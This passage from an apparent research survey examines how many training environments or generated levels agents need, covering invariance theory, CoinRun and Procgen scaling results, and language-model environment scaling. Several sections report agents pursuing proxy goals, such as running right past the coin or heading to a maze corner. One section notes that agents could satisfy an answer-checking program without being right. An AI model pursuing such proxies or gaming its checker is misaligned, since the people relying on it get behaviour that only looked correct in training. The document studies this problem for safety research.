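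If there are k classes and their averages move independently, each new environment reveals k directions, so the learner needs only d/k + 1 environments, with d/k rounded up. A task with many possible answers therefore needs fewer environments than a yes-or-no task with the same spurious features.

Their second algorithm compares variances and needs only two environments. It subtracts one environment's covariance matrix (the table of how strongly each pair of measurements varies together) from the other's. The invariant part cancels. What remains covers every spurious direction because, in the model, all the spurious features have the same variance within an environment, and that variance changes between environments. If half of the spurious features had kept the same variance in both environments, the algorithm would have treated them as invariant.

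Chen and colleagues used a less convenient model, in which an adversary can choose each environment's covariance matrix for the spurious features, but the environment then adds its own random matrix to it. The data are still a linear mixture, and each environment still supplies unlimited examples. Their method, iterative feature matching, needs a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of d.

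The method divides the environments into small groups and uses a new group in each round, keeping the largest set of directions whose covariances match across that group. Invariant directions always match. A representation with many spurious directions would have to match many covariances by chance, so a few environments are enough to rule it out. Each round at least halves the number of spurious directions with high probability, so removing a thousand of them takes about ten rounds. Using a new group each time matters because a combination that matched by chance in one group is unlikely to match in the next. Each round needs a constant number of environments, up to further logarithmic factors.

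Chen and colleagues prove that under the same assumptions, including random covariances, IRM can still fail with d or fewer environments. In some cases, any linear classifier that is accurate enough on the training environments is wrong at least half the time when the averages of the spurious features change sign.

| Method | What has to differ between environments | Environments needed | For d = 1,000 |
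|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | Averages of the spurious features | d + 1 | 1,001 |
| Subspace recovery, two mirrored classes | Averages of the spurious features | d + 1 | 1,001 |
| Subspace recovery, ten classes | Averages, independently for each class | d/10 + 1 | 101 |
| Iterative feature matching | Covariances, at random in every direction | grows like log d | about 10 small groups |
| Subspace recovery from variances | One variance that all spurious features share | 2 | 2 |

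The reductions in the lower rows come as much from what an environment changes as from better algorithms. A learner may need only a few sources if they disturb every spurious feature in an unrelated way. Two hospitals may differ in their scanners, patients and paperwork at once, but they may not differ in every feature that matters. A level generator can be designed to supply such variation, but only in the features its program controls.

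Extra environments also have a drawback if some useful features are not universal. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that each additional environment can only shrink the set of features that are invariant across all of them. A learner restricted to that set must discard a feature that predicts well in most environments but fails in one, even if it would have been useful in most future environments.

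### When more environments do not help

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found a case where the practical version of IRM fails with infinitely many environments. They reduced the coloured digits to two bits, one for whether the digit is low or high and one for its colour. The digit bit agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment, while the colour bit agrees with it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other.

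They then reversed the colours, so that colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The predictor that uses only the digit had a loss of 0.18, the same as in training. Ordinary training produced a predictor with a loss of 0.28, while practical IRM produced one with a higher loss, 0.38. All three still gave the yes-or-no answer that the digit indicated, so the colour harmed the last two predictors' confidence but not their accuracy.

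The shortcut explains this. It checks whether a constant multiplier would help, which gives one equation per environment, and in this problem that equation is linear in the colour's reliability. A predictor that satisfies it at two levels of reliability therefore satisfies it at every level. Adding any number of environments in which colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time doesn't change the choice of predictor. The full version of IRM, which considers every possible classifier, gets the right predictor from two environments. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with these percentages, practical IRM lost its advantage over ordinary training but did about as well.

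They also asked when invariance across training environments extends to new ones. If the environments vary continuously along some scale, training on every environment in the first quarter of the scale may still not be enough, because the correlations can behave differently beyond it. If the variation is analytic, meaning so smooth that any short stretch of the curve determines the rest, and there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, then almost any two environments are enough for the full version of IRM. The training data cannot show which of these cases applies.

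Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more general negative result for features that mix nonlinearly, as they do in images. They construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training environments and the spurious ones everywhere else. It resembles an agent that gets the coin except under certain conditions, where it runs right instead. With a thousand spurious dimensions, one version of their construction differs from the correct predictor on at most about one training example in 37 trillion. Once the averages of the spurious features are a few standard deviations away from their averages in every training environment, it behaves almost exactly like a predictor from ordinary training. If the correlations reverse strongly enough, it is wrong about 97% of the time.

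Only covering the range of possible environments protects against every predictor of this kind. If the spurious averages can vary widely relative to the noise, the number of environments needed grows exponentially with d, much like listing every combination of binary features. But the theorem proves only that such a predictor exists and nearly satisfies IRM's practical test, not that training would find one. Kamath and colleagues also note that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation in effect memorize them.

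### A limit for every algorithm

Could a better algorithm avoid these problems? Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (2024), prove a lower bound that applies to any algorithm, even with unlimited data from each environment. In their hard case, each environment settles the label of each input by something like the toss of a biased coin, and the learner has to find out which label is more common across environments. Any amount of data from one environment reveals only how that environment's coins landed, so the environment counts as one observation. (The household robot's 20 homes counted as only 20 draws for the same reason.)

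In the worst case, the learner needs at least on the order of V/ε² environments to come within ε of the best possible error rate. V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the learner's rules can label in every possible way. Halving the excess error takes four times as many environments. For linear rules over p features, V is p + 1, so the bound grows linearly with p. For unrestricted rules over p binary features, V is 2^p.

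The lower bound is compatible with methods that need only two or log d environments, because those methods assume that the invariant features behave identically in every environment, while the bound allows the labels themselves to differ between environments. The bound does imply that no method can work with so few environments without an assumption of that kind.

The same researchers trained networks on coloured digits with between 4 and 192 environments, drawing the colour's reliability at random for each one, and tested them where colour carried no information. The best possible accuracy there is 75%. Ordinary training reached 67.0% with 4 environments, 73.1% with 20 and 74.4% with 192, so most of its gain came by 20 environments. IRM rose from 55.0% to 72.9% but stayed behind. However, the set-up favours ordinary training because the colour was equally likely to correlate with the label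 in either direction in each new environment, so its effect averaged out as environments accumulated. The effect would not average out across real sources that all had the correlation in the same direction.

### How far apart the environments are

The number of environments also leaves out how much they differ. Zhou and colleagues measure this with a separation γ, which in the simplest case is the largest gap between any two environments in the average of any one spurious feature. In a linear model with k invariant dimensions and d spurious ones, they find that the learner fails below a critical amount of data and succeeds above it. The total across all environments is proportional to

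k × d / γ².

Doubling the separation therefore cuts the data requirement to a quarter, and raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 cuts it 36-fold. For a fixed total number of examples, the formula gives the same result whether they come from five environments or fifty. In simulations with 20 features, the same increase in γ raised the share of invariant features the method correctly identified from 20%, the level expected from guessing, to 100%.

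The formula assumes that the environments differ in every spurious direction by an amount comparable to γ, so two extremely different sources may not be enough. For example, two environments with very different grass and identical skies have a large γ but provide no evidence about the sky. In this model, E environments can expose at most E − 1 directions, so Zhou and colleagues' general condition for identifying the invariant features again requires d + 1 environments. A few very different environments can work better than many similar ones when the few differ in all the directions that matter, or when the spurious features have a simpler structure. Zhou and colleagues' standard simulations used only four environments for 16 spurious features, but the methods received the features separately instead of as an unknown mixture, and so could check them one by one.

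Computation may be another obstacle. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which an exhaustive search would find the invariant feature from a modest amount of data, but any fast algorithm that found it would also solve a problem they assume is intractable. The construction works with two environments. On simulated problems inspired by it, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. The proof covers worst cases and depends on the intractability assumption, and Zhou and colleagues list several kinds of structure that make fast recovery possible.

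### Choosing the environments

A designer who can choose the environments should need fewer than one who cannot. The clearest result on this comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer tries to infer an agent's reward from its behavior. The observer can rarely identify the reward from one environment, since an agent that runs right towards a coin could want either the coin or the right-hand end.

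Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons for the ambiguity. Some reward functions express the same preferences in different ways, which they regard as a superficial problem. Others lead to the same behaviour only because the observer has not seen the agent in a situation where they conflict, and observing the agent in new environments can fix that. Their "environment" is a whole decision problem in which the agent acts, so it is closer to a level than to a data environment.

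They prove that an observer who may choose any environment can identify a reward function over d states to within ε from a number of environments proportional to log(d/ε). For a thousand states and a precision of 0.01, log₂(d/ε) is about 17. For example, suppose each environment offers the agent a choice in every state between that state's reward and some known amount. Each choice halves the range of possible values for that state's reward, and each environment tests all the states at once.

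If p binary features describe a state, there are d = 2^p states, so log₂(d/ε) is p plus a constant. With twenty features, there are about a million states, but log₂(d/ε) is only about 27. The number of chosen environments therefore grows in proportion to p, even if the reward can depend on the features in any way. Full enumeration of levels needed 2^p for such unrestricted rules. However, 27 single choices cannot determine a million separate values, so the observer has to see what the agent would do in a great many states of each environment.

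Amin and Singh also consider an observer with a limited set of environments to choose from and only a few demonstrations from each. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the environment that should eliminate the largest volume of remaining reward functions. The environments it selects are nearly as informative as the best possible selection, but it needs more of them by a logarithmic factor. A designer could test a trained game agent similarly, by building the level for which the remaining explanations of its behaviour give the most different predictions.

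The proof assumes that the agent competently pursues one fixed reward in every environment. An agent that has learned a mixture of habits may not have such a reward. In CoinRun, for example, the network's value estimates and its actions followed different correlates of the coin. Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the agent already has a goal, whereas a game agent's goal forms during training. A designer who identifies a proxy after training knows which levels to add, but not how many the agent will need.

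### From linear classifiers to trained agents

None of the theorems on invariant learning covers a deep network that learns by acting. They mostly assume linear mixtures, unlimited data and a learner that finds the exact optimum. With finite data, even the right predictor usually fails an exact test of invariance, because random error makes its best classifier slightly different in each environment. Kamath and colleagues show that if the percentages in their two-bit problem shift by about half a point, the best predictor that an exact version of practical IRM allows can be one that always outputs zero.

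The threshold of d + 1 is also hard to apply to a network, since nobody can count the spurious dimensions it might use. Some of the linear methods do help once a network has computed nonlinear features. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues applied subspace recovery to the hidden-layer features of trained networks, and accuracy improved on the groups of examples where the networks had done worst. Iterative feature matching transferred less directly. Its first stage ignores the labels, and Chen and colleagues expected it to miss the informative features in digit images, so for networks they tested a modified method that matches features while learning to predict the labels.

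Some game agents may not need invariance methods. If an agent can always see the coin, adding levels with displaced coins penalizes running right, even if nobody records which generator made each level. The survival bound from the previous section fits that case better than d + 1 does. But if the coin starts out of view and is usually to the right, heading right is a sensible way to look for it. More levels from the same generator will keep rewarding that guess, so the designer has to vary how often the coin is on the right, or make it equally likely to be on either side.

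A classifier gets feedback on every labelled photograph, including those it misjudges, but an agent gets reward only for what it does. An agent that always runs right may therefore never get evidence that reaching the coin on the left is rewarded. A source of levels that would in principle separate the goal from its proxy can then have little effect until the agent explores enough to reach the coin.

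## Test performance against the number of generated levels

The counting arguments and proofs leave out most of what happens when a deep network learns a game by playing it, so researchers have to measure how many levels such a network needs. They train separate agents on 100 levels, 500, 1,000 and so on, then test each agent on levels it has never played. Plotting performance against the number of training levels gives two curves, one for training levels and one for unseen levels, and the distance between them is the generalization gap.

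Two OpenAI studies made these curves a standard tool. The first, in 2018, used CoinRun, and the second, in 2019, used Procgen, a suite of 16 games that grew out of CoinRun. In the CoinRun study, Cobbe and colleagues credit slightly earlier work by Zhang and others, who trained agents on different numbers of simple grid mazes and found that the agents could memorize a large number of them.

### CoinRun with two sizes of network

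Cobbe and colleagues trained two kinds of network on eight fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply. The smaller network had three convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and the larger network was deeper. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, regardless of the number of levels. The researchers then tested each agent over 10,000 episodes with no further learning, and repeated the experiment five times with new sets of levels. The table gives most of the results, as percentages of levels completed.

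| Training levels | Smaller network, training levels | Smaller network, unseen levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 99.39 | 66.58 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 99.16 | 80.25 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 | 72.51 | 97.71 | 84.84 |
| 2,000 | 92.65 | 75.60 | 97.82 | 90.92 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 97.70 | 95.87 |
| 8,000 | 88.94 | 84.02 | 98.13 | 97.29 |
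| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 98.04 | 97.77 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 98.11 | 98.29 |

With 100 levels, both networks completed nearly all of their training levels but only two thirds of the unseen ones. Agents with an unlimited supply got through about two million levels in the same number of time steps, so an agent with only 100 must have played each about 20,000 times, which gave it plenty of opportunity to memorize them. If an arrangement of walls and background occurs in only one training level, it identifies that level, and the network can learn to time its jumps using the background alone. The background is then correlated with the right move by chance, and the gap between training and test performance shrinks as more levels break such correlations.

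At 4,000 levels, the gap between performance on training levels and unseen levels was about 12 points for the smaller network and less than 2 for the larger one. By 16,000 levels, the gaps were 1.7 and 0.3 points. Between 100 levels and an unlimited supply, the smaller network's gap shrank by about 32 points, of which 23 came from doing better on unseen levels and 9 from doing worse on training levels. With an unlimited supply, it still failed one level in ten, although it had almost no gap.

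The larger network also needed far fewer levels to reach a given score. When trained on 500 levels, it completed 80% of unseen levels, while the smaller network needed between 4,000 and 8,000 training levels to do the same. With 2,000 training levels, it did slightly better than the smaller network ever did. But with only 100, the two networks did equally well on unseen levels, so a better network doesn't make up for having hardly any variety in training.

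This is the opposite of what we would expect from the counting formula, since a larger network can form more rules. The formula gives only a sufficient number of levels, so the result doesn't contradict it, but it shows that a network's capacity is a poor guide to how many levels it needs. Cobbe and colleagues also found in the 16-game suite that wider networks trained on 500 levels performed better on unseen levels. The smallest network they tried learned almost nothing.

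Regularization, meaning any change to training that discourages memorization, also reduces the number of levels needed. Cobbe and colleagues tested several methods with the larger network and a fixed set of 500 CoinRun levels:

- penalizing large weights in the network
- dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training (switching off 10% worked best)
- covering random rectangles of the image with random colours
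- batch normalization, which rescales the signals passed between layers

All of these methods improved performance on unseen levels. Combining three of them worked only slightly better than using the best one alone, so the researchers suggested that the methods address similar causes of poor generalization.

Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than any of these methods, although the researchers doubled the training time for those runs because learning was slower. In one version, they sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. The randomness probably helped because a memorized sequence of jumps is less useful when any jump may go wrong. In the earlier maze experiments by Zhang and others, however, randomizing actions or starting positions often failed to prevent memorization.

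### Scores that keep rising after the gap has closed

In supervised learning, a larger training set is usually harder to fit, so performance on the training examples falls as the set grows. In CoinRun, the smaller network followed this pattern up to 8,000 levels. In harder games, training scores can fall and then rise as the number of levels grows.

The clearest case is CoinRun-Platforms, a variant in which several coins are scattered across the platforms of a larger level. The agent has to explore, sometimes retracing its steps, and avoid moving monsters. Each coin earns 1 point, and collecting all of them earns another 9. Cobbe and colleagues added memory to the larger network for this game and trained it for two billion time steps, eight times as long as in CoinRun.

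| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.04 | 2.22 |
| 400 | 12.16 | 5.74 |
| 1,600 | 10.36 | 8.91 |
| 6,400 | 11.71 | 11.38 |
| 25,600 | 12.23 | 12.21 |
| 102,400 | 13.84 | 13.75 |
| 409,600 | 15.15 | 15.18 |
| Unlimited | 15.96 | 15.89 |

As the number of levels grows, the training score first falls because memorizing becomes less effective, then climbs above its starting point. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the climb to an implicit curriculum. A large collection contains levels of every difficulty, and skills the agent learns in the easier ones help it in the harder ones.

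Exploration is part of the same explanation. In the 16-game study, Cobbe and colleagues chose one difficult level from each of eight games and trained an agent on that level alone. After 200 million time steps, the agent still scored zero in all eight because it almost never found a reward by accident. A larger set of levels includes some that an unskilled agent can finish by luck. The same should apply to displaced coins, since even an agent that always runs right might bump into a coin placed just behind it and begin to learn from that.

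CoinRun-Platforms also shows that agents can benefit from more levels even when the gap between training and test scores is small. At 6,400 levels the gap was only 0.33 points, but agents trained on unlimited levels scored 40% higher on unseen levels than those trained on 6,400. None of the agents had finished learning after two billion steps. With unlimited levels and about six billion steps, the average score reached about 20.

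Cobbe and colleagues used training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels for the 16 games. Agents overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, training scores rose once the set was large enough. In a few games, the gap was small because the agent did badly on both training and unseen levels.

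The researchers also presented the levels in a fixed order, as many older video games do, with the agent moving on only when it completed a level. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress, although they rarely got beyond the twentieth. Shuffling the levels showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Variety also seems to matter when agents learn partly from demonstrations. In *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) trained agents both by imitation of recorded play and by trial and error. In two of the 16 games, the diversity of the recordings mattered more than how well the recorded agent had played.

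### Why plain mazes needed more levels than CoinRun

RandomMazes, the third game in the CoinRun study, looks much simpler than the others. Every cell is a wall, an empty space, the goal or the agent. Each level is a square maze with sides of 3 to 25 cells, and the agent has 500 time steps to reach the goal. The table gives the percentages of mazes that Cobbe and colleagues' agents solved.

| Training mazes | Training mazes solved | Unseen mazes solved |
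|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.09 | 68.13 |
| 4,000 | 92.94 | 77.79 |
| 16,000 | 99.19 | 87.49 |
| 32,000 | 98.62 | 93.07 |
| 64,000 | 98.64 | 97.71 |
| 128,000 | 99.06 | 99.10 |
| Unlimited | 98.83 | 99.36 |

The gap was still about 12 points at 16,000 levels and disappeared only at 128,000. In CoinRun, 4,000 levels were enough to bring the larger network's gap below 2 points. In the mazes, 32,000 were too few, but 64,000 were enough.

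Over most of the range, from 1,000 to 64,000 levels, each doubling added about 4 to 6 points on unseen mazes. The gap closed less evenly. Under the usual bound for learners that tolerate errors, quadrupling the number of levels should halve the largest possible gap. Here the first quadrupling reduced the gap from 24 points to 15, the second to 12, and the third to 1. Extrapolating from small training sets is therefore risky, since someone who had stopped at 16,000 levels would have badly overestimated how many more were needed.

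The mazes needed many more levels than CoinRun, even though CoinRun has more visible features, such as patterned backgrounds, saws, enemies, boxes and lava. The number of visible features therefore cannot be the only thing that determines how many levels are needed. It may still matter a good deal, since the two games differ in several other ways.

One difference between the mazes and CoinRun is the variety of layouts. The mazes contain few kinds of object, but those objects can be combined in many ways. There are 100,352 ways to join the cells of a 4-by-4 square into a maze without loops, and more than 557 million for a 5-by-5 square. An agent in CoinRun can mostly deal with one obstacle at a time, and jumping over a gap works the same way wherever the gap is. In a maze, the correct turn at a junction can depend on walls far away, so the agent can directly reuse less of what it learns in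 one maze in the next.

The maze agent also saw only the 9-by-9 patch of cells around it, so it needed a memory to track where it had been. Cobbe and colleagues noticed that even in CoinRun, agents with a memory generalized less well than agents that could read their speed from the screen. But memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The CoinRun-Platforms agents had the same kind of memory and also had to explore, and their generalization gap had nearly closed by 6,400 levels, although they trained for eight times as long.

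The Maze game in the 16-game suite is a closer comparison for RandomMazes. It generates mazes with the same algorithm and in the same range of sizes, but the agent sees the whole maze and has no memory. Cobbe and colleagues report that each of the 16 games needed at most 10,000 levels. If that holds for Maze, the restricted view and the memory together account for many of the levels that RandomMazes needed. But the artwork and the length of training also differed, so this evidence is only suggestive.

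These experiments show that the number of training levels needed can differ more than tenfold between games. None of them added features to a game while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show whether that number grows like log p, like p, or faster, where p is the number of correlated features.

### Level count and interpretable features

A score shows how often an agent succeeds but not what it responds to. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, looked inside networks trained on CoinRun to find out. They worked with the value function, which is the network's running estimate of how likely it is to complete the level, and traced which parts of the image raised or lowered it. In a network trained on an unlimited supply of levels, they could assign recognizable objects to many of the network's internal features, such as coins, saws, and enemies moving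 left. ("Feature" here means a pattern of activity inside the network rather than a property of the level.)

To check these labels, the researchers edited the network to suppress its feature for saws. The share of levels it failed because of saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. Making the saws invisible instead raised the share to about 32%, so the edited network evidently still had other ways of detecting them.

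When a network was trained on only 100 levels, its value function rose smoothly through each level, as if it had memorized how many steps were left. The features behind the value function responded mainly to irrelevant background objects. The generalization gap reflects this reliance on chance correlates.

Hilton and colleagues then chose seven different numbers of levels and trained two networks for each. Two researchers, who were not told how many levels each network was trained on, separately judged how interpretable eight of its features were. The table gives averages over the two networks and, for interpretability, over both researchers.

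| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Interpretability began to rise at about the point where performance on unseen levels improved sharply. But the judgements were rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features as interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the value function, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. They describe the results as mainly illustrative.

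Their diversity hypothesis, which they consider "highly unproven", is that interpretable features tend to appear at whatever level of abstraction the training data varies. CoinRun's generator randomizes the arrangement of objects, and the interpretable features were in the layer that detects objects. The artwork has only a handful of visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed to have memorized small combinations of colours that identified these patterns. If this is right, varying the layout does little to stop a network from relying on colour shortcuts. A designer would need to vary each kind of property separately, and 100,000 layouts would provide very little variety in anything the generator leaves fixed.

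Varying a property may not be enough to stop a network from relying on shortcuts. Hilton and colleagues retrained their network with procedurally generated artwork, but a method that constructs images to show what a network responds to still produced only shapeless clouds of colour. They suspect that the game is too easy to require much visual ability, so simple shortcuts still worked.

### A closed gap and the wrong goal

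After training on 100,000 levels, Hilton and colleagues' networks completed 99.5% of those levels and 99.3% of unseen ones. But the coin was at the right-hand end of every level, so these scores don't show whether the networks had learned "get the coin" or "go right".

Regularization doesn't remove this ambiguity. Hiding a random patch of the screen makes it harder to memorize a level, but the coin is still at the right-hand end.

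The networks' internal features don't settle the question. Every CoinRun level ends with a coin and a long wall. Suppose the value function should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. Hilton and colleagues point out that the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, with much the same result. These two weightings would give different value estimates if a coin appeared without a wall.

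Their network did detect coins. It once mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and its estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98%. A network can use the coin to predict success without steering towards it, so this doesn't show that the agent was pursuing coins. Koch, Langosco and colleagues describe "move right" as a habit in the agent's actions, which nobody could have identified with a simple feature of the image.

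Testing on levels from another source is more informative, because those levels may not share the correlations in the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues mention earlier experiments by Justesen and others in which agents' performance on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator had made their training levels.

### Problem generators for language models

Since 2025, researchers have measured similar curves for language models, usually counting "environments" instead of levels. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "environment scaling" to mean three different things: collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under fixed rules, and building new worlds with different rules.

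In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 problem generators. Each produces unlimited problems of one type, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and checks the answers automatically. A generator corresponds to a whole game in the earlier experiments, and a problem corresponds to a level. They trained four language models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 generators, then tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 other generators. Every increase in the number of generators improved accuracy for all four models. Since a single generator supplies endless problems, the improvement must have come from the variety of problem types.

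*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how different kinds of training variety reduce a model's loss, defined as the negative logarithm of its success rate. The paper fits a curve in which the part of the loss that more variety can remove is proportional to D^−α, where D is the number of distinct items. (This α is unrelated to the distinguishing share.) The exponent was 0.07 for new random seeds in the same world, 0.28 for changes to the world's structure, such as different tools or rules, and 0.44 for new worlds, such as an unfamiliar software project. Doubling the number of seeds therefore removes about 5% of the removable loss, compared with 18% for structures and 26% for worlds.

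In one comparison, He et al. kept the total number of environments at 64 and varied the number of software projects they came from. Success on unseen projects was 18.0% after training on 64 variants of one project and 26.1% after training on eight variants of each of eight projects. With few environments, adding more tasks had almost no effect. As in the theory of invariant learning, adding examples from the same source was a poor substitute for adding sources.

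Each added training environment tends to improve test performance less as the number grows. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with nearly 2,000, and the gains became smaller after 500. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns when comparing 50, 75 and 85 environments, but this is weak evidence because the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10.

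More environments can give worse results if the training time is fixed. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, trained models that work with images on a pool of 200 environments. Training on 30 of them, chosen to cover many abilities without overlapping or conflicting, improved performance over the untrained model by 96% on average, compared with 43% for the full pool. Thirty environments drawn at random from the pool's existing categories did about as well as all 200. The researchers acknowledge that some environments may have had too little training time.

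Variety from other sources can reduce the benefit of adding environments. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) trained models to imitate worked solutions to problems from Zeng and colleagues' generators, then used reinforcement learning on other puzzles. Going from 16 generators to 399 added up to 6.4 percentage points on unseen puzzles. When the solutions came from twelve teacher models, the same increase added less than half a point.

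The models that Kabra and colleagues trained in a single fictional world did about as well in a new world of the same size, and only slightly worse in one ten times larger. The same program generated all the fictional worlds, so a new one has different people and facts but the same rules, which makes it closer to a new seed. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the large benefit of new worlds in the experiments of He and colleagues.

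As with CoinRun, success on unseen environments measures competence. Zeng and colleagues built 400 generators, and in all of them a program checks the answer. If the checks are correct, the goals "find the right answer" and "find an answer that the program accepts" earn the same reward in every environment, so another generator of the same kind would not separate them.

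## Experiments that vary how often the goal and the proxy come apart

If a proxy matches the goal in every unseen level, we can't tell from an agent's success on those levels whether it learned the goal or the proxy. To find out how many exceptions an agent needs, researchers have varied α, the share of training levels in which the goal and the proxy differ. These experiments test one proxy at a time, but they show how large a share of the training levels may be needed to separate that proxy from the goal.

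### Moving the coin in a few levels

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on sets of levels that differed in how often the coin appeared in a random place instead of at the right-hand end. They tested each agent on levels with randomly placed coins and counted how often it missed the coin and went to the end. To distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill, they also counted how often the agent died or got stuck on its training levels. Agents trained with random coins in 2% of levels ran past the coin far less often than agents trained with none, and larger percentages reduced this further.

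Langosco and colleagues compared these results with their baseline, in which the coin is invisible and the agent can hit it only by accident. An agent that ignores visible coins should miss them as often as invisible ones. The agent trained without displaced coins missed them less often than in the baseline, so seeing the coin may have influenced it somewhat. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, hiding the coin made almost no difference to the reward of an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level.

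An agent can often reach the coin without seeking it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always on the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random position. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's advantage probably came from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from seeking the coin, since the researchers watched it jump against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

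Armstrong and colleagues scored their agents differently from Langosco and colleagues, so the percentages may not carry over exactly. But if running right misses a random coin in about 41% of levels, then an agent that runs right would lose the reward in fewer than 1% of training levels when 2% of them have random coins. Langosco and colleagues tried no shares between zero and 2%, so an even smaller one might have worked.

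### Small displacements

Shah and colleagues often moved the coin away from the end of the level, but only a short distance. In one version, they spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level, at intervals of a tenth of its length, so at least two thirds of the coins were short of the end. Agents trained this way also collected coins everywhere else in the level, where they had never seen one during training.

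Small displacements were much less effective in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random places in a region around that corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

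This could happen because the agent learns the proxy "go to the corner, then take any cheese nearby", which adds at most a short detour in training. Until the region is large enough for the detours to matter, that proxy has an α near zero however many levels the designer adds. The proxy "go to the corner" would not easily explain the result, because it fails often even with a small region. In a region three cells wide and three high, the cheese is away from the corner in eight levels out of nine.

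A CoinRun agent could likewise have learned to run to the last fifth of the level and then look for the coin. It may not have done so because it passes displaced coins on its way to the right, so it only has to react when one appears. By contrast, a mouse in a maze may have to turn the other way at its first junction. This explanation is untested, but the two games show that the same kind of variation can be enough for one proxy and far too little for another.

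### Episodes that end too early

In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, the goal and the proxy diverge over time rather than between levels. The agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for touching a monster, unless it has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

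The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so in short episodes an agent that always prefers shields earns nearly the same reward as one that prefers them only while there are monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and got fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained on 200. Every agent trained for at least three billion steps, but the 25-step agents spent hardly any of that time without monsters.

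An agent's skill determines how soon it reaches situations where the goal and the proxy differ. In Shah and colleagues' Tree Gridworld, an agent earns reward for chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. At first the agent was too clumsy to cause a shortage, so training rewarded every improvement in chopping. It reached situations that separated the goal from the proxy only after it had become skilled enough to cut down nearly all the trees. It then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned restraint. In a version where no trees grew back once all were gone, the forest never recovered.

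### When ignoring the goal is near-optimal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied the share α directly, first in theory. As before, ε is how far the average reward after training can fall below the best possible, and training can produce a policy that follows the proxy if α is no larger than ε. Their first theorem also shows how badly such a policy could perform in deployment.

Suppose that α ≤ ε, that a larger share β of deployment levels is distinguishing, and that on each of those levels some proxy-optimal policy loses more than C. Then training could return a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best average there.

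For example, suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, with α = 0.005, ε = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8. A policy that always follows the proxy loses at most 0.005 in training, so it counts as near-optimal, but it can lose more than 0.72 in deployment.

When the share of distinguishing levels, α, is just above ε, the theorem doesn't rule out a policy that follows the proxy on some of those levels and the intended goal on the rest. Since the policy loses at most 1 on each level where it fails, it can fail on a fraction ε/α of them and still be within ε of the best. This fraction falls gradually as α rises. With ε at 0.01, it is a half when α is 0.02 and a tenth when α is 0.1.

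### Three small worlds

To see how training works in practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze worlds on a 13-by-13 grid. A program places the walls at random, and the agent is again a mouse. Each world has one generator for ordinary levels and another that produces mostly distinguishing levels.

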